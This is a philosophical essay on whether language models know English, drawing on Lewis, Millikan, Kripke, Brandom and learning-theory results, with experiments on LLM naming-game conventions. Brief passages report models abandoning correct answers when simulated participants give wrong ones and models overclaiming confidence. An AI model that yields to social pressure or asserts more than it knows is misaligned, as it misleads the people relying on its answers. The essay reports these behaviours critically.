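The same difficulty makes it hard to use the abstract view against machines. If a language model cannot know English because it has no contact with the abstract system, then people cannot know English either. People do have contact with tokens, which they hear, read and produce, but a language model has had contact with trillions of them. Postal himself gives tokens an essential role. In a passage quoted in languagehat's hostile blog post *Postal BS* (2025), he writes that people could not communicate with sentences unless mental tokens of them were connected to physical things that others can perceive. A chatbot's replies are physical things of this kind. The theory of abstract objects has no bearing on whether the model has anything that deserves to be called a mental token, which is a question about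 the model's internal workings.

### Three ways of being related to a language

The abstract view does not on its own determine who is competent, just as arithmetic does not determine who can add. *Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics* (2013), a blog post titled after a remark of Lewis's, argues that describing the function from strings to meanings is a different job from describing how an agent "grasps", "implements" or "uses" it. To say who knows English, one has to choose a relation between speaker and system, such as computing the function, representing it, or belonging to a population that uses it.

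A machine that computed English in Lewis's sense would take any string and return its meaning, or return nothing if the string was not English. Results on minimal pairs and similarity of meaning suggest that language models approximate parts of this function. People only approximate it too, since they fail to understand sentences whose clauses are nested too deeply.

But a system that approximately computes one function also approximately computes many others. Imagine a language exactly like English, except that any sentence of more than a million words means the opposite of what it means in English. Everything that any person or model has produced fits this language as well as it fits English. Saul Kripke raised a problem of this kind about following rules, which affects human speakers as much as machines. Computing a function is also a weak requirement. A pocket calculator computes addition,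 at least for numbers that fit on its display, but few people would say it knows arithmetic.

Theorists have asked which languages a transformer can recognise, treating a language as a set of strings and recognition as telling its members from other strings. The answers depend on how they idealise the network. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that, as strings get longer, a transformer of fixed size becomes less and less certain whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even. He also proved that a simplified transformer cannot check whether brackets of two kinds are correctly nested to any depth. David Chiang and Peter Cholak later constructed a transformer that answers the odd-or-even question correctly at every length. Nested brackets matter more for grammar, because clauses nest similarly. Shunyu Yao and colleagues proved in 2021 that transformers can handle brackets nested up to any fixed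 depth. That may be enough for English if Karlsson is right that deeply nested clauses almost never occur. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers become much more powerful if they can write out intermediate steps before answering. With enough steps, they can recognise any language that an ordinary computer can recognise in a reasonable (polynomial) time, including every language that a context-free grammar generates. Like the theorem about approximating any continuous function, these results concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, and training may never find that setting.

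**Representing the function.** A speaker might know a language by having an internal grammar that generates it. This is close to the structure requirement on the cognitive view, and Lewis was sceptical of it. *i before e lewis language and languages* (2012), a post on a blog sympathetic to Chomsky, picks out three of Lewis's claims. The first is that a language does not determine which grammar generates it. The second is that he knew of no promising way to make objective sense of the assertion that a population uses one grammar rather than another that generates the same language. The third is that people might use a language without having any internal grammar.

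One grammar could build the string of "very"s in "very very very old" by adding each new one on the left, and another by adding it on the right. Both generate the same strings with the same meanings, so no amount of output could distinguish them. Lewis's doubt is easier to answer for a language model, because researchers can change its internal states. Two grammars with different intermediate stages predict different effects when someone alters one of those stages. Experiments have made such changes on a small scale, by erasing grammatical number in BERT and transferring the signal for a gap in Pythia. The results support the idea that the models represent parts of English grammar, though nobody has recovered a whole grammar from a model.

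The post also questions Lewis's starting point, the idea that a person who acquires a language acquires something that assigns meanings to strings. According to Botha, Chomsky considers languages artificial when they are conceived as sets of sentences, because they are then too far removed from the mechanisms people learn and use. So for Chomsky, a speaker has the procedure, and the set of pairs is a by-product of it.

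Of the possible relations between a speaker and an abstract language, Lewis preferred belonging to a population that uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* explains that a community realises an abstract language when its members adopt it as a convention governing what they think and do. This explains how one language out of infinitely many can be the language of a town. It also handles small differences between languages well. Katz and Postal thought that British English contains "Give it me" and American English does not, so that these are two languages with most of their sentences in common. Which of them somebody speaks depends largely on the people they talk to.

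A chatbot is hard to place on this account. It was trained on both British and American text and can write either variety on request, so its history does not place it in one community. People use its sentences, but they also use the sentences in a phrasebook, which is not a member of any population. To be a member, the chatbot would have to take part in the convention in some stronger sense, and whether it does depends on what a convention requires of those who keep it. A speaker's competence is therefore partly social, even though the language is abstract.

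### Producing sentences without identifying the language

Whichever relation one chooses, a chatbot's fluency does not prove that it has that relation to English, though fluency is the most tempting evidence. Two results in learning theory show that a system can produce new and correct English sentences without having worked out what English is.

In 1967 Mark Gold described language learning as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language K from a list of candidates that the learner can consult. The adversary then shows the learner strings of K one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. The learner sees no ungrammatical strings and gets no feedback. After each string, the learner guesses which language on the list is K. The learner identifies K in the limit if, from some step onwards, every guess is right, even if the learner never knows this.

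The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan changed what the learner has to produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, keep Gold's game but ask the learner for a new string of K at each step. If Sₜ is the set of strings shown up to step t, and oₜ is the learner's output at that step, the learner generates in the limit if there is some step t* such that

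oₜ ∈ K − Sₜ for every t ≥ t*

In words, every output from then on belongs to K and is not among the examples.

Suppose that the only sentences are "The keys are very old", "The keys are very very old" and so on, and that the list has three candidates. Language A allows any number of "very"s from one upwards, B allows only even numbers, and C allows only multiples of three. The numbers in this table count the "very"s in each sentence:

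| Shown so far | Candidates that still fit | New sentences sure to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 12 | A, B, C | 18, 24, 30, … |
| 6, 12, 4 | A, B | 2, 8, 10, … |
| 6, 12, 4, 9 | A | 1, 2, 3, … |

The learner only has to produce sentences that belong to every candidate language consistent with the examples so far. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the set of such sentences the closure of the examples. A learner that stays within the closure makes no mistakes in this game, even at the start, when it cannot tell the candidates apart.

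Now suppose that the secret language is B. After the sentence with four "very"s, the learner can produce correct sentences forever, but no example will rule out A, because every sentence of B is also a sentence of A. The learner can still identify the language in the limit by guessing B until an example rules it out, then C, then A. Here the guess of B is right from the start, but the learner can never be sure of it. No fixed number of examples guarantees a right guess either, because the adversary could make all of them sentences of even length whether the secret language is A or B.

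### Why a longer list makes identification impossible

With infinitely many candidates, identification can fail altogether. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove this using whole numbers in place of sentences. Each candidate is an evenly spaced sequence that either starts at some number and goes up for ever, or continues for ever in both directions. The candidates include "every whole number from −1 up", "every whole number from −2 up" and "every whole number".

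The adversary shows −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "from −1 up", because that would be the right answer if the adversary continued this way forever. Once the learner makes this guess, the adversary shows −2 and resumes counting upwards until the learner guesses "from −2 up". Then the adversary shows −3, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the right answer is "every whole number", and the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely often.

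Generating from the same list is easy. A learner who has seen 3 and 7 knows that 11, 15 and 19 must belong, because every evenly spaced sequence that contains 3 and 7 and increases forever also contains those three numbers.

For some lists the closure contains no new strings, so the general proof needs another idea. Call a candidate critical if it fits the examples so far and lies wholly inside every earlier candidate on the list that also fits them. The proof then runs as follows:

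1. K eventually becomes critical and stays so. Only finitely many candidates come before K on the list, and any of them that lacks some string of K drops out when the adversary shows that string. Those that remain contain all of K.
2. Of any two critical candidates, the later one lies inside the earlier one.
3. So once K is critical and the learner has searched far enough down the list to include it, the last critical candidate found so far is either K or a part of K. Any new string from it is correct.

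This works for every list of infinite languages, even an infinitely long one. The learner never discovers which candidate is K and may keep changing its hypothesis forever.

The drawback is that the learner may produce only a small part of the language. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only whether the output is valid, not how much of K the learner produces. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs, and the learner's early mistakes with hallucination. Allowing some mistakes does not always let a learner produce more of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that, for any error rate above zero and any share of a language up to a half, there is a collection of languages on which a learner can achieve exactly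 that error rate and share but cannot improve either. Such collections must be too large to list, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner eventually stops making mistakes on any collection that can be listed.

### What fluency does and does not establish about a real model

Someone listening to the learner in the second row of the table would hear only correct sentences, and could not tell whether the learner took the language to be A or B, or had formed no opinion. A learner can therefore produce new, correct sentences without end and never identify the language. This theorem supports critics who say that a chatbot's fluency does not prove that it knows English. But it shows only that such a learner is possible, not that any actual model is one. Children who speak fluently could also be in this position.

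A better test would go beyond the sentences a model produces on its own. A learner that uses only familiar constructions may be unable to judge rare but correct sentences, or strings that are nearly correct. Minimal pairs built from unusual constructions test this ability, so they are better evidence than a long, fluent conversation.

Real models also break nearly every rule of the game. Their training text contains only a finite part of English, along with mistakes, code and other languages, and their output includes occasional errors and repetitions. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, relax the rules to allow for some of this, and show that a learner held to a looser standard can cover strictly more of a language when the adversary permanently withholds a large part of it. Posttraining gives models feedback, which Gold's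 learner lacks, but mostly on whether a reply is helpful and only incidentally on whether it is grammatical. The theorem also assumes that K is on the learner's list. A network of a given size, with weights stored to limited precision, has only finitely many settings, and English may not correspond exactly to any of them.

The most important difference is probably that nobody chooses training text to mislead the model. Sentences occur with characteristic frequencies, which a learner can use. In the example, a learner who had seen a thousand sentences and no odd number of "very"s would have good reason to favour B over A, although A would still be possible. James Horning showed in 1969 that probabilistic context-free grammars, unlike Gold's languages, can be identified from randomly sampled text. So a language model may have come much closer to identifying English than the worst case suggests.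 *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes generation in the limit as an architecture-independent model of the problem, and a different kind of result would be needed to show what transformers trained on ordinary text do.

The game's candidate languages are also only sets of strings, while Lewis's languages pair strings with meanings. Suppose a language had exactly the same sentences as English, but "left" meant right and "right" meant left. A learner who had identified the full set of English sentences would not know which of the two languages it had learned. A model trained on text that people write has more evidence than a list of grammatical sentences would provide, because speakers of the other language would write that people in Britain drive on the right.

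## If a language is a set of conventions, can a model follow them?

Lewis used conventions to connect abstract languages with the people who speak them, and, as Grindrod notes, most defenders of the social view also explain languages in terms of conventions. A convention is a regularity that members of a group follow because the others do, although a different one would have worked as well. North Americans drive on the right because other North Americans do, but driving on the left would work just as well. The word "because" is difficult to interpret. Lewis explains it in terms of people's beliefs and desires, and it is unclear whether a chatbot has either. The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains it mainly in terms of copying, which language models do very well.

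### Lewis's six conditions

Languages can hardly have begun with an agreement, since people would have needed a language to reach one. Lewis therefore wanted to explain how a group could have a convention without ever agreeing to it. He started from coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. On the version of his account given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a regularity is a convention in a group if these conditions nearly always hold:

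1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone believes that the others conform.
3. That belief gives each person a good reason to conform too. If I expect you to drive on the right, I had better do the same.
4. People prefer general conformity to slightly less than general conformity. One driver on the left is one too many.
5. Some other regularity could have met the previous two conditions.
6. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

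In a language, the regularity is that people are truthful and trusting in it. A speaker is truthful in English if she says an English sentence only when she believes what it means, and trusting if she believes what other people's English sentences mean. The philosopher Jeff Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, applies this to single sentences. Roughly, "The keys are at reception" means what it does in a town because people there ordinarily say it only if they believe the keys are at reception, ordinarily come to believe this when they hear it, and expect the same of one another.

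According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis revised his 1969 definition of convention to cover trust. The first definition covered only regularities of action, and believing what someone says is not an action. Under the revised definition, a person's reason for conforming can be a reason to believe something as well as a reason to act.

Wayne Davis and Bernard Williams question whether speakers are generally truthful, and so whether people have a convention of truthfulness. Truthfulness also doesn't sustain itself the way driving on the right does. Almost all drivers want to avoid a collision, but many speakers want to deceive, and a trusting audience gives them a reason to lie. So sometimes saying false things does not by itself make a chatbot less able than people to follow such a convention.

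### Testing a chatbot on the conditions

We can partly check whether the company chatbot conforms to the convention by counting how many of a thousand replies about keys, prices and opening hours are true. But Lewis defines truthfulness by what the speaker believes. A receptionist who says that the keys are at reception, unaware that a colleague has just taken them, is being truthful. One who says it to deceive and happens to be right is not. If the chatbot gives a false reply because nobody has updated a file, it seems to make the same mistake as the first receptionist, but that would require it to believe the file. Trust raises the same problem. If a visitor types that she has already collected the keys, the chatbot will probably stop sending her to reception, as it would if it believed her.

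A language model learns to predict what people write, including their lies, jokes and mistakes, so its predictions alone don't show that it meets the condition about expecting others to conform. Expecting someone to write "The moon landing was faked" is different from expecting the sentence to be true or the writer to believe it. Perhaps the network also represents which writers are reliable. That would be closer to what Lewis has in mind, but we would have to examine the network to find out.

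The third condition requires other people's conformity to give the chatbot a reason to conform. Their conformity is certainly a cause, since the chatbot writes English because people wrote English in its training text. A driver who learned that everyone would start driving on the left tomorrow would do so too, and a chatbot can do something similar within a conversation. If a visitor explains that her firm calls its keys "badges", the chatbot can use "badges" from then on. Whether her usage gives the chatbot a reason, or merely causes a change in its output, depends on whether it has beliefs and aims.

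A preference for general conformity is even harder to find in the chatbot. The company and its customers prefer that people use English words in the usual way. Posttraining may lead the chatbot to ask a visitor to rephrase a garbled question, as someone with that preference would. But it would also do this if its training had only rewarded clarifying questions.

Common knowledge requires beliefs about other people's beliefs, and further beliefs about those beliefs. A chatbot can write a good summary of Lewis on this subject, but that is poor evidence that it has such beliefs, because it was trained on many similar summaries.

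The condition that another regularity could have served is the only one that does not depend on the chatbot's psychology. Finnish would have worked as well as English, and engineers could have trained the same network on Finnish text. Every other condition involves beliefs or preferences, if only in the definition of truthfulness.

On Lewis's account, being a party to a convention requires the right expectations, beliefs and preferences as well as conformity. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that if conforming only meant never saying anything untruthful in a language, a person could conform by never saying anything in it. Most readers would then conform to the convention for Basque, because they have never spoken it.

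Whether a chatbot can follow the conventions of a language therefore depends on what a belief is. If a belief is any internal state that represents how things are and guides what a system does, a chatbot may have enough beliefs to meet several of the conditions, and researchers could look for those beliefs. If having beliefs requires consciousness, nobody knows how to establish that a chatbot has any. Either way, English remains a convention even if one speaker doesn't meet Lewis's conditions, because they need only hold nearly always.

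Another difficulty is that Lewis explains the meaning of words by the contents of thoughts. People must have the belief that the keys are at reception before a convention can link a sentence with it. It is hard to see which thoughts a system that learned from text could have before it had language. But Henry Jackman argues that people are a problem for Lewis here too. He thinks Lewis needs speakers to be "conceptually autonomous", roughly, able to have their thoughts without depending on how others use words. Work by Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge suggests that speakers who share a language are not autonomous in this way.

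### Burge's isolated society

Burge also objected, in 1975, that Lewis credits ordinary speakers with too much insight into what they are doing. He imagined an isolated society with a single language, whose members believe on religious grounds that no other language is possible. Their language is as conventional as anyone else's, but it fails Lewis's common knowledge condition because they do not know that another language would have served.

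Burge agreed with Lewis that conventions are arbitrary, but thought that their arbitrariness depends on the situation, and that nobody need be aware of it. A society's language is arbitrary because it arose by historical accident and its members could have learned a different one with about as much effort, for much the same purposes. He added that inertia, superstition and ignorance, as well as enlightened self-interest, help to keep conventions going.

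Burge's example is convincing, and accepting it means dropping a requirement that would have excluded many people as well as the chatbot. A young child, for instance, speaks English without having thought about whether there are other languages. But the members of Burge's society still believe what they tell one another and want to be understood. Someone who accepts his correction can therefore keep most of the beliefs and preferences in Lewis's account, so it remains uncertain whether the chatbot can follow conventions.

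### Millikan's conventions without reasons

Millikan's account of convention drops the beliefs and preferences altogether. On this account, which *Language conventions made simple* applies to language, a convention is a reproduced pattern that spreads partly by weight of precedent. A pattern is reproduced if earlier instances shape later ones, so that if people had done it differently before, they would do it correspondingly differently now. Shaking hands is an example. Weight of precedent means that people copy the pattern because others have done it, rather than because it works better than the alternatives. People also learn from their parents to loosen a stuck lid by putting the jar in hot water, but they keep doing that because it works, so it is not a convention.

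This account does not require participants to be rational. A society that kept its customs purely through unreflective conformity would have conventions in Millikan's sense. Not everyone has to conform, either. *Millikan, meaning and minimalism* explains that her conventions are not strict regularities, because speakers often use a form for unusual purposes and hearers often do not believe what they are told. This also answers the objection that people lie too much for Lewis's convention to exist.

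A language model does very well by this standard, because its English depends on earlier English in the way that Millikan requires. When Kallini and colleagues trained small models on English with the number marker moved four words after the verb, the models learned to put it there, which is evidence that the patterns they produce depend on precedent. Pretraining also adjusts the weights towards whatever people wrote, whether or not another wording would have been better. The model predicts "keys" where an English speaker would write it because that is what English speakers have written.

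A chatbot does some things because they work rather than because they are conventional, much as people run a stuck jar lid under hot water. Reinforcement learning on computer code, for example, rewards programs that work, and a programming trick that spreads for this reason is not a convention. But people also follow conventions in some things and do what works in others.

### Is a corpus the right thing to copy from?

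However, copying can be too easy to count as following a convention. A photocopier reproduces the sentence "The keys are at reception", and would have reproduced "in the safe" if the original had said that, but it doesn't speak English. A follower of Millikan can answer that the convention is a pattern of use, and the words are only one part of it. English speakers typically produce that sentence when the keys are at reception, and hearers typically respond by believing it or going there. The photocopier copies the words whatever the circumstances.

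A chatbot that writes "in the safe" after someone updates the company's file does more than this. It has picked up part of the connection between the sentence and the circumstances, as well as the sentence itself. It can also act as the hearer, for example by answering in French when a visitor asks for it. A model reproduces a use to the extent that its words vary with the facts as a speaker's would, and it resembles the photocopier when it produces a stock phrase whatever the facts.

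Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, raise a different worry when they discuss experiments in which a model often abandons its correct answer after seeing several simulated participants give the same wrong one. People conform to a group partly because they want its approval. The model learned to conform from text, and the "participants" are lines in a prompt, which cannot approve of anything. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated regularity, since human communities have kept it going and the models that display it have not.

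One could say the same of a chatbot's English. A child learns from people who keep talking to her, whereas a base model learns from records of conversations it took no part in. This difference is no objection on Millikan's account, because her definition doesn't require the copier to belong to the community that set the precedent. It matters to anyone who thinks that a convention's members must keep maintaining it.

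But that requirement is hard to apply to people. Suppose a woman leaves Leeds in 1970, moves to a country where nobody speaks English, and keeps a diary in English for fifty years. Her English will be out of date, and nobody will be there to correct it, but she still writes English. Unlike her, the chatbot has never lived among English speakers, but it deals with them every day. Its English may be out of date until its makers train it again, but people read what it writes and act on it.

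### What groups of models settle on

Some researchers have put models in a situation where they have only one another's behaviour to follow. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) used the naming game, one of the simplest coordination problems, which psychologists have also run with people. They ran it with groups of 24 copies of the same model. At each step, the program paired two copies at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each copy's prompt contained a record of its last five games and an instruction to maximise its score, but did not mention a wider population.

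Suppose an agent's partner will choose a certain letter with probability q. The agent's expected score from choosing that letter is

100q − 50(1 − q) = 150q − 50

The expected score is −35 when all ten letters are equally likely and 100 when everyone uses the same letter. The best choice is always the letter that the partner is most likely to use, so expecting others to use a letter is a reason to use it too, as Lewis's third condition requires.

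The experiments used three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of agents settled on a shared letter with every model, and within 15 rounds with all but the oldest Llama model. The result held for groups of up to 200 agents and lists of up to 26 letters. In two-letter games, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated its letter after a match (99.4% of the time) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%).

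Groups also came to favour particular letters, even when individual agents had no preference. In the two-letter game with Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M about half the time in their first and second games, but 56% of the time in their third. The shift arose because agents responded unevenly to mirror-image histories. For example, an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this add up as agents keep playing one another, and the group usually settles on M.

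The researchers then took groups that had already settled on a letter and added committed agents, which always used the other letter. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. With models, the share needed ranged from 2% (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

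Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspect that the models were reproducing research in their training data. They showed 14 models the game's instructions and asked what the instructions resembled. Most identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argue that this strategy would leave the group divided, because different pairs would match on different letters and then keep repeating them. Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked the models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent.

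That is a good reply to the charge of recitation, but it also makes the result a strange convention by Lewis's standards. The group conforms, and another letter would have worked as well. Yet if those answers reflect what the agents think is happening, they have no beliefs about what the group does, let alone common knowledge of it. The researchers supplied the preference for matching by writing the scores into the prompt. Millikan's account fits much better, since each agent repeats a letter because of what happened in earlier games.

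Later work gives reason for caution about how much the groups negotiate. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game on twelve small open models, and ten of them formed conventions. With five models, both agents chose the first name on the list in each of the first twenty pairings. When each agent got the names in its own random order, those five models still settled on a single name, but took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, the earliest point at which the test could detect agreement. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents shared a prior preference for certain names but also did some negotiating. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the letters for each agent, but when they let agents choose from the whole alphabet, every group settled on A, so the choice can hardly have been an accident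 of each group's history.

Group size also affects which convention a group adopts. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had groups of agents choose between two words, and used probabilities taken from each model to simulate much larger populations. As a group grew, one word won more often, and above a certain size it won whenever the group reached agreement. That size was as low as two agents for one model and word pair and about ten thousand for another. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of the runs in a small population and all of them in a large one.

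Whether the winning word in a large group is a convention depends on which account one accepts. Lewis requires only that another word could have served. Burge requires that the choice arose by historical accident, but here the outcome follows from the agents' initial dispositions. Anagnou and Salge count the result of the original experiment as a norm because different runs ended differently, but they do not count results above Flint's threshold as norms.

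The naming game is far from a language because its letters do not mean anything. Lewis's example of a signalling convention was the sexton who put lanterns in a belfry to tell Paul Revere whether the British were staying put, coming by land or coming by sea. Each signal corresponded to a state of affairs and a suitable response. Agents in the naming game have nothing to report, so they can succeed without being truthful or trusting. The experiments show that models can adopt and maintain an arbitrary regularity among themselves, which is an ingredient of a shared language.

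### Chatbots' favourite words

Conventions can also pass between models and people. Chatbots overuse certain English words, most notoriously "delve", and researchers have looked for these words in speech, which is less likely than writing to be a chatbot's text. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) transcribed about 280,000 talks and presentations from the YouTube channels of academic institutions. In the 18 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, speakers used words such as "delve", "meticulous", "realm" and "adept" up to 51% more often than in the previous three years. An expanded version of the study added more than 770,000 podcast episodes and also found an increase in words that ChatGPT favours.

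Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek (2025) examined 22.1 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. They found a moderate increase in the use of words associated with chatbots, but no consistent change in the use of their synonyms. A general shift towards more formal talk should have made both more common, so the difference is evidence against that explanation.

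Neither study shows who picked up a word from a chatbot. An academic may read a talk from a script that ChatGPT polished, and a podcaster may pick up "delve" from colleagues or from articles. Some of these words may have been growing more popular anyway. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether chatbots caused the change they found. Both samples overrepresent educated people who talk about technical subjects, so they are weak evidence about English speakers in general.

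If the effect is real, chatbots are now part of the chain of precedent that Millikan describes. People set the precedents in the training text, a chatbot reproduces some of them more often than people do, and people then copy the chatbot. This doesn't show that chatbots are members of the language community, because dictionaries and television have also changed how people speak without being speakers.

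### Collins on who makes new language

The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), thinks that models stand outside the groups in which languages develop. He argues that English is located in English-speaking society rather than in any brain. Nobody spoke it before there were groups of English speakers, and no individual controls how it changes. People join such a group by immersing themselves in its talk and activities, and they absorb what it knows as a thermometer takes on the temperature of its surroundings. A language model instead analyses the language that groups have left on the internet. Collins finds its success stunning and says that models "can nearly succeed in mimicking membership of those groups."

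His argument does not depend on consciousness. He says he would happily live among zombies if they imitated people well enough, so he would not fault the chatbot for lacking inner beliefs, as a follower of Lewis might. He cares about whether it takes part in shared activities. When scientists run into something unforeseen, for example, they have to agree on what to look for and what counts as a result, and they develop new ways of talking as they do so.

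This is a reasonable account of how new conventions start, and it would exclude a model that only continued old texts. But a deployed chatbot can also use a word that someone has just made up, as Claude did with "glart", and it may be changing which words people choose. Models in the naming game also settled on shared names, though they chose from a given list. Collins's best reply would be that a word enters English only when a community takes it up, and that people still decide this. That is true at present, but people could come to treat models' contributions differently.

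Collins also draws a conclusion about science, separate from his claim about language. According to the magazine's strongly worded introduction to the essay, AI can never make a genuine scientific discovery unless it is involved with practising scientists. Collins himself allows that computers can make discoveries no human has made, provided they work in a "closed space" with clean data or fixed rules. He puts chess, protein folding and mathematical problems in this category.

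In November 2026, the newsletter *Understanding AI* reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Computer checks confirmed the proof. In October, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post "The Mathocalypse", the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

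These results refute any claim that AI cannot make major discoveries, though Collins had already made an exception for mathematics. Still, if, as they suggest, a closed space can include problems that experts could not solve without a new construction, then working in one is much less of a limitation than the comparison with chess implies. Collins could point out that Alpöge, a practising mathematician, guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis. But Collins's main claim concerns sciences in which people must first decide what counts as data, as astronomers did in Kepler's time, and a mathematical proof does not test this.

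## Can a model be held to what it says?

For Lewis, following a convention depends on what people believe and prefer, and for Millikan it depends on what they copy. Some defenders of the social view also require speakers to be answerable to norms, so that they can use a word wrongly, owe a reason for a claim or break a promise. A parrot that squawks "reception" when the keys are elsewhere has made no mistake about where they are. If a chatbot writes "reception" in the same situation, it is not obvious whether the chatbot has made a mistake or only the people who rely on it have.

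### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued that it is hard to find any standard of correctness inside a single speaker. Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" she has always meant quus, which works like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

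x quus y = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. All her earlier sums fit both addition and quus, so they cannot show which one she meant. She might reply that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Her dispositions do not settle the question either, because she is disposed to make some mistakes and would die before finishing sums with enormous numbers. Above all, facts about what she will answer do not establish what she ought to answer.

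Kripke noticed that appealing to a machine does not solve the problem. Real machines are finite, and their parts wear out and jam. Whether a given output is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended the machine to do, so the sceptic can ask the same question about what the designer meant.

Wittgenstein, as Kripke reads him, concedes that nothing about the woman, considered alone, settles what she means. Other people are still justified in saying that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough. They correct children whose answers differ, and they rely on people whose answers agree, as a customer relies on a grocer to add up the bill. Correctness therefore depends on a community's practice. Many philosophers doubt that this solves the problem, since the sceptic can ask whether the whole community means plus or quus.

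If Kripke is right, no inner fact fixes what a person means, so lacking one doesn't put a chatbot at a disadvantage. On his account, whether it means anything depends on whether it has a place in a practice in which people correct one another.

### Does human feedback correct a model?

Pretraining doesn't seem to count as correcting a model, because it penalises the model for departing from what people wrote, whether or not they should have written it. If a document contains "68 + 57 = 5", training on that document makes 5 a more probable answer.

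Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes closer to holding a model to what it says. A human rater who ranks a reply low is judging that it was worse than it should have been, much as a teacher does by putting a cross beside a child's sum. But raters judge several qualities at once, so a polite wrong answer may rank above a blunt correct one, and most of the scores come from the reward model rather than a person.

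Lasting corrections to a model also usually happen outside the conversation. If a visitor tells the company's chatbot that the keys were not at reception, the correction can affect the rest of that conversation, but it does not usually change the model's weights. A child whom a neighbour corrects remembers the correction in later conversations. Eventually people trust her answers, and she starts to correct theirs.

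Human feedback probably counts as correction in Kripke's sense, because people apply their own standards to the model and adjust it to meet them. But people also do this with kitchen scales. Kripke explains how a community can have standards, but says too little about how a participant in the practice differs from an instrument that participants adjust.

### Keeping score

The philosopher Robert Brandom gives a fuller account of participation in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He describes language as a game of giving and asking for reasons. To assert something is to take on a commitment. To understand an assertion is to keep track of what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to it. Each player keeps a score of this kind for the others. Suppose a human receptionist tells the visitor where the keys are:

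| What happens | The receptionist's commitments | Is she entitled to them? |
|---|---|---|
| She says, "The keys are at reception." | The keys are at reception, so they are not in the safe. | Yes, unless someone has reason to challenge her. |
| A colleague says that he put them in the safe this morning. | The same as before. | Not until she answers him. |
| She looks in the drawer and says, "You're right, they've gone." | The keys are not at reception. | Yes, because she has looked. |

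If somebody asks the visitor how he knows, he can also refer them to the receptionist, who then has to defend the claim.

A stronger claim needs better backing. A speaker needs better evidence to say "The keys are certainly at reception" than to say "The list has them at reception." *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies this point to language models that overclaim. A reader may treat an overconfident sentence as a sound premise and draw further conclusions from it, and the model will never have to account for them.

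Brandom contrasts a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it does not treat "That's red" as a reason for "That's coloured" or as ruling out "That's green". A chatbot can usually draw both conclusions when asked. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) nevertheless holds that algorithms do not keep score themselves, although their outputs prompt people to do so.

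That is plainly true of a phrasebook. It needs more argument for a chatbot, because Brandom's players keep score in practice, by drawing consequences, noticing conflicts and withdrawing claims. A chatbot that stops sending people to reception after learning that the keys are in the safe has done a little of this. But in experiments, models have abandoned correct answers after several simulated participants gave the same wrong one. A good scorekeeper gives up a claim when someone undermines her reasons for it, and the number of people who disagree is usually a weak reason to give one up. People give in to groups too, so the difference may be one of degree, which researchers could measure.

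### "I promise to hold them until Friday"

John Searle, another philosopher, thinks that commitment belongs to language itself. In *What is Language?* he objects that textbooks divide language into syntax, meaning and sound, treat its use as something separate, and so leave commitment out. When the receptionist says that the keys are in the drawer, she intends to produce those words and intends them to be true only if the keys are there. Because she does this with a public device whose purpose everyone knows, she has committed herself to the keys being there. She cannot use the sentence in the ordinary way and decline the commitment.

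In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle analysed a promise as an undertaking by the speaker to do something in the future that the hearer would like done. A sincere speaker also intends to do it, but an insincere promise is still binding. Otherwise, someone who never intended to keep a promise could not break it.

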